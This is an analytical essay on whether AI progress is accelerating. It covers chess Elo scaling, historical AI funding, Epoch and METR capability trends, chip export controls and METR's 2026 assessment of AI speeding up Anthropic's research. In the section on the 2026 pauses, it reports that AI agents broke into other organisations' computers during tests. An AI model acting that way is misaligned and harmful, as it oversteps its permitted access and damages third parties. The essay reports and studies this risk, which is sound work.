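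His better argument is about chess. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them. The best programs' ratings rose linearly, by about 50 points a year for more than thirty years, even though both computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially.

According to CITP, there will be no intelligence explosion if designing AI is like chess. If a machine's speed at improving machines depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, each thousandfold increase in intelligence adds the same amount to that speed. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly. Thorstad cites similar patterns in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computing power brought linear gains.

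Readers objected that Elo ratings are already logarithmic. A 100-point lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.2. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year therefore improves its odds by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. In his reply, also for CITP, Felten agreed that the two scales give identical predictions and that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential. He preferred Elo because chess players had chosen it long before the argument about AI. That is a sensible reason to rate chess players by Elo, but it doesn't show which scale matters for designing machines.

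Ord's partial answer is that taking a measure's logarithm can turn exponential growth into a straight line but can't remove an infinity. For example, suppose a quantity reaches 10 after 3.9 years, 100 after 3.99 years and 1,000 after 3.999 years, and keeps rising in this way towards infinity at year four. Its base-10 logarithm reaches 1, 2 and 3 at the same times, and also passes every level before year four. Two people who disagree about the scale can therefore still agree about whether growth is heading for infinity in a finite time.

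This works only if both measures can rise without limit. Suppose a system succeeds at 99 percent of its tasks, then 99.9 percent, then all of them. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord warns that the length of task that AI can complete, a popular measure of its progress, has the same weakness. That length could become infinite for the kinds of tasks in the test while the system still lacked other abilities, such as learning from a few examples.

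Chess has a ceiling on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited research that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600. The best program on his graph was rated about 3400, and AlphaZero, then new, perhaps 3500, so he expected progress to level off within a few years. AI research may have a ceiling too, but nobody knows where it is.

To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, the useful thing to measure is how much sooner the next improvement arrives when the current AI helps to make it. A company could estimate this by giving similar research projects to teams with and without the AI and comparing how long they take. The result would be in weeks or months saved, so it wouldn't depend on whether AI ability is measured in Elo ratings or odds.

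## Does AI progress now depend on money and politics?

AI progress depends heavily on money. Between 1960 and 1990, AI researchers got almost no benefit from cheaper computing because they spent less and less on each machine. Today's steady progress requires inputs that multiply every year. Politics affects who can buy chips and which models reach the public, but no measure yet shows that export controls or the safety pauses of 2026 have slowed progress in the world's best AI.

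### Thirty years without faster machines

General computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at around one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) blames this mainly on funding. The table shows what AI researchers typically paid for a computer, according to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998).

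| Period | Price of a typical computer for AI research |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million |
| 1970s | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 |
| 1990s | a few thousand dollars |

Political events explain much of this. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the American government funded AI research partly in case the field suddenly succeeded. Military research funding fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and the leading laboratories used a single model of computer, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, for most of the 1970s. In Britain, a damning official review in 1973 ended most government support. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the American defence research agency cut its AI programmes soon afterwards.

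Besides budget cuts, another reason was that the number of research groups grew and researchers liked having their own machines. The $1 million that bought one shared computer in the 1970s could buy a hundred workstations in the late 1980s, each about as fast as the old machine. Total computing power had risen a hundredfold, but no single program ran faster. In a published exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it was the typical one, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

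Computer chess is a useful comparison because it kept its funding. Companies such as IBM and Cray lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to beating the world champion in 1997. The rest of AI picked up only after 1990, when machines could hardly get any cheaper and the power available to each program began to double every year. By 1998 it had reached 500 MIPS, and programs were reading text and recognising speech. Chess may suit fast computers better than other problems do, and sponsors probably chose it because its progress was easy to see. Still, computing power per dollar improved for everyone in the thirty years before 1990, and most of AI gained little from it.

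Moravec's forecast for the 2020s also shows how much budgets matter. He estimated that matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. He was roughly right about the hardware, since Nvidia's RTX 4090 of 2022 comes close to that speed if one operation counts as one instruction. But he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. AI companies have since spent far more than that to train single models, so the speed of a $1,000 computer was a poor guide to when capable AI would arrive.

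### Steady progress from multiplying inputs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Thirteen successive record-holders lie within about two points of that trend line. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. As with chess ratings, a straight line on this scale needn't mean that ability grows by equal amounts.

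So the pace changed once and has since been fairly steady. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024 and estimated that progress had sped up by 90 percent. But Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on only three of four measures. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

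METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the time horizon at 80 percent success was doubling every 4.2 months.

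The measure is running out of hard enough tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update still had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best model it tested in spring 2026 had reached that level. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of 2026.

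The chips, staff and investment going into AI have grown rapidly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff every year from 2023 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. Sales help pay for this, and Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

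At these rates, the world had about eleven times as much AI chip capacity in 2026 as in 2024, but the index still rose by about 14 points a year. Chipmaking followed the same pattern, with density doubling on schedule only while companies hired more researchers, though AI's inputs have grown far faster. The index's steady rise doesn't show that progress would continue at the same pace if spending stopped growing. Spending also can't keep growing this fast for long. If those four companies raised their investment by 77 percent every year, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year.

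The evidence that the extra inputs matter is more direct for AI than it was for the chip industry. Some companies release models of several sizes, trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power, or compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared such models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, and the relationship was similar in both families, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models.

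### If spending on compute slows

Whitfill and his co-authors also estimate how much AI would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. They use Jones's equation, with the compute that companies use for experiments as the only research input. Compute then contributes to AI progress both by training larger models and by helping to find better methods. If both compute and time horizons have grown at constant rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

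Suppose the best model can do tasks that take a person two hours, and the length of tasks the best model can do doubles every seven months. Reaching tasks that take a person a month of work, or about 167 hours, requires just over six doublings, which take less than four years. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling takes fourteen months and the same progress takes more than seven years.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, which have compute growing at its old rate until about 2028 and then slowing. Models would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would succeed at 80 percent of them seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

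These dates are already outdated, since time horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed and company budgets have changed. The model also assumes that AI researchers couldn't keep progress going without more compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted a milder slowdown, partly because companies would invest more in better methods, and expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Epoch AI, in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, thought the obstacles to growth in compute, power and data up to 2030 could probably be overcome. But all these forecasts make AI progress depend on compute, research effort or both, and companies have to pay for each.

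### Chip exports and the Chinese lag

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

The table uses Epoch's scores to estimate how far Chinese companies were behind American ones. It lists six Chinese models that each had the highest score of any Chinese model when released, and shows how much earlier an American company had released a model that scored at least as high.

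| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
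| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The lag shrank sharply, widened during 2025 and then narrowed again. These figures are rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K3 alone allows a lag of three to seven months, but they contain no evidence that the controls made Chinese companies fall steadily further behind.

The controls may still have had an effect. All six models came out after the controls began, so there is no earlier lag for comparison, and without the controls Chinese companies might have caught up completely. They had also stockpiled chips, could rent computing power abroad, and could train their models partly on the output of American ones. A country that copies the leader improves at about the leader's rate, as the Soviet Union did when it copied IBM's computers, so a short and fairly stable lag is weak evidence of how fast Chinese companies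 could advance alone.

Export controls are also unlikely to have affected the world's best score. American companies, including Google, held the record throughout this period, so the controls could have lowered the score only if, without them, a Chinese company would have taken the lead or Chinese research would have helped the leaders more.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work for safety reasons after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

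After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Capabilities Index shows no clear effect, but a short pause would be nearly impossible to detect. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. Epoch's trend predicts a score of 168.8 for a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 165.2 to 175.0. A company could therefore lose three months of progress, or 3.5 points, and still land inside the range.

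Looking at only a few months of the index can also be misleading. In late August, the best score was still 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. That was about two months of progress below the trend. The gap had opened before the pauses began, though it might have looked like their effect. Then OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch scored it at 167, nearly two points above the trend.

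The latest figure comes from Globaia, a website that displays Epoch's data. It lists a best score of 174, apparently from November or later, which would be well above the trend but within Epoch's range. This is weak evidence because Globaia lists the original GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table lists it at 126, so they may use different versions of the index. But if 174 is roughly right, the pauses did not cause a large slowdown in the best public models.

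Public scores are not enough to determine what happened inside the companies. If a company shelves a finished model, that model stays off the index even if research continues at full speed. A pause in training may not affect the scores for months, because the next models released will be ones the company had already trained. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, so its partial pause evidently did not stop it from developing new models.

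### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May. This figure doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold.

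The fullest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They estimated that scores on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

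Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. If progress had sped up 1.9-fold, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

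Epoch's public scores show how sensitive such estimates are to the end date. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then 1.7 times as fast, by about 22 points a year, up to the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic had set no new record by mid-August, and ending the calculation then reduces the ratio to 1.4. Some of the gain was catching up, since Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI in September 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the public scores could be read as a single jump, but that the unreleased models make the acceleration hard to deny.

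Outsiders can't check those models. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said publishing the details could help rivals go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important part of the case.

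Employees' estimates are much higher and less reliable. On average, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a similar survey because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging such effects. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent. Even if the twelvefold figure were right, Anthropic's models have improved only about twice as fast, so something other than staff productivity, such as the supply of chips for experiments, must limit the pace.

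A doubling of the pace may not lead to further doublings. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI's help to keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, each extra point on the Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared and is rising.

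If each point on the index raises research productivity by 15 percent, productivity doubles every five points, or about every four months at the current pace. At 9 percent, doubling takes eight points, or about seven months. If Anthropic's employees really became twice as productive within a few months, the company may already be near the threshold, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how much the models' scores rose in that time.

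The threshold is also very uncertain. In a METR note about the paper (2026), two of its authors call these estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also distinguishes progress on narrow, easily checked tasks from progress on the wider range of work that matters to the economy. AI might speed up improvements to code whose results a computer can test, and then run out of improvements to make. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

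Several writers expect a weaker effect. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding AI agents brings more wasted and repeated work, so progress will be closer to linear. METR's later evidence suggests that AI's help is no longer negligible. But METR measured only one company over one year, so this evidence can't rule out that friction will soon slow the process.

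### Slowing down together or being overtaken

On 12 September, during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes his appeal to the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, agreeing on the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to the Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

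METR's findings strengthen Amodei's case for acting early. If AI is already doubling the pace of AI research, companies have less time to test each new generation of models before the next arrives. METR saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

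The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would take over, and the evidence supports this for a company acting alone. In June 2026, Anthropic's best model scored less than one point higher than OpenAI's. If Anthropic alone had stopped, the world's best score would have been set back by about three weeks of progress. This is why Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

It is less clear whether Chinese companies could take over from the Americans. In July, the best Chinese model was about five points behind. If American companies had then halved their pace to 7 points a year while Chinese companies kept gaining 14, the Chinese companies would have caught up in about nine months. But this assumes that they can keep up their pace without more advanced American models to learn from, and with limited access to the best chips. If they can't, an American slowdown would slow them too,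 and the American lead would last longer.

AI may also be easier to restrain than most profitable technologies. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Governments that agreed on a limit could therefore monitor a few factories and large data centres. But the AI companies that would have to slow down earn growing revenue from each new model, and Anthropic was preparing to go public in the month METR published its findings.
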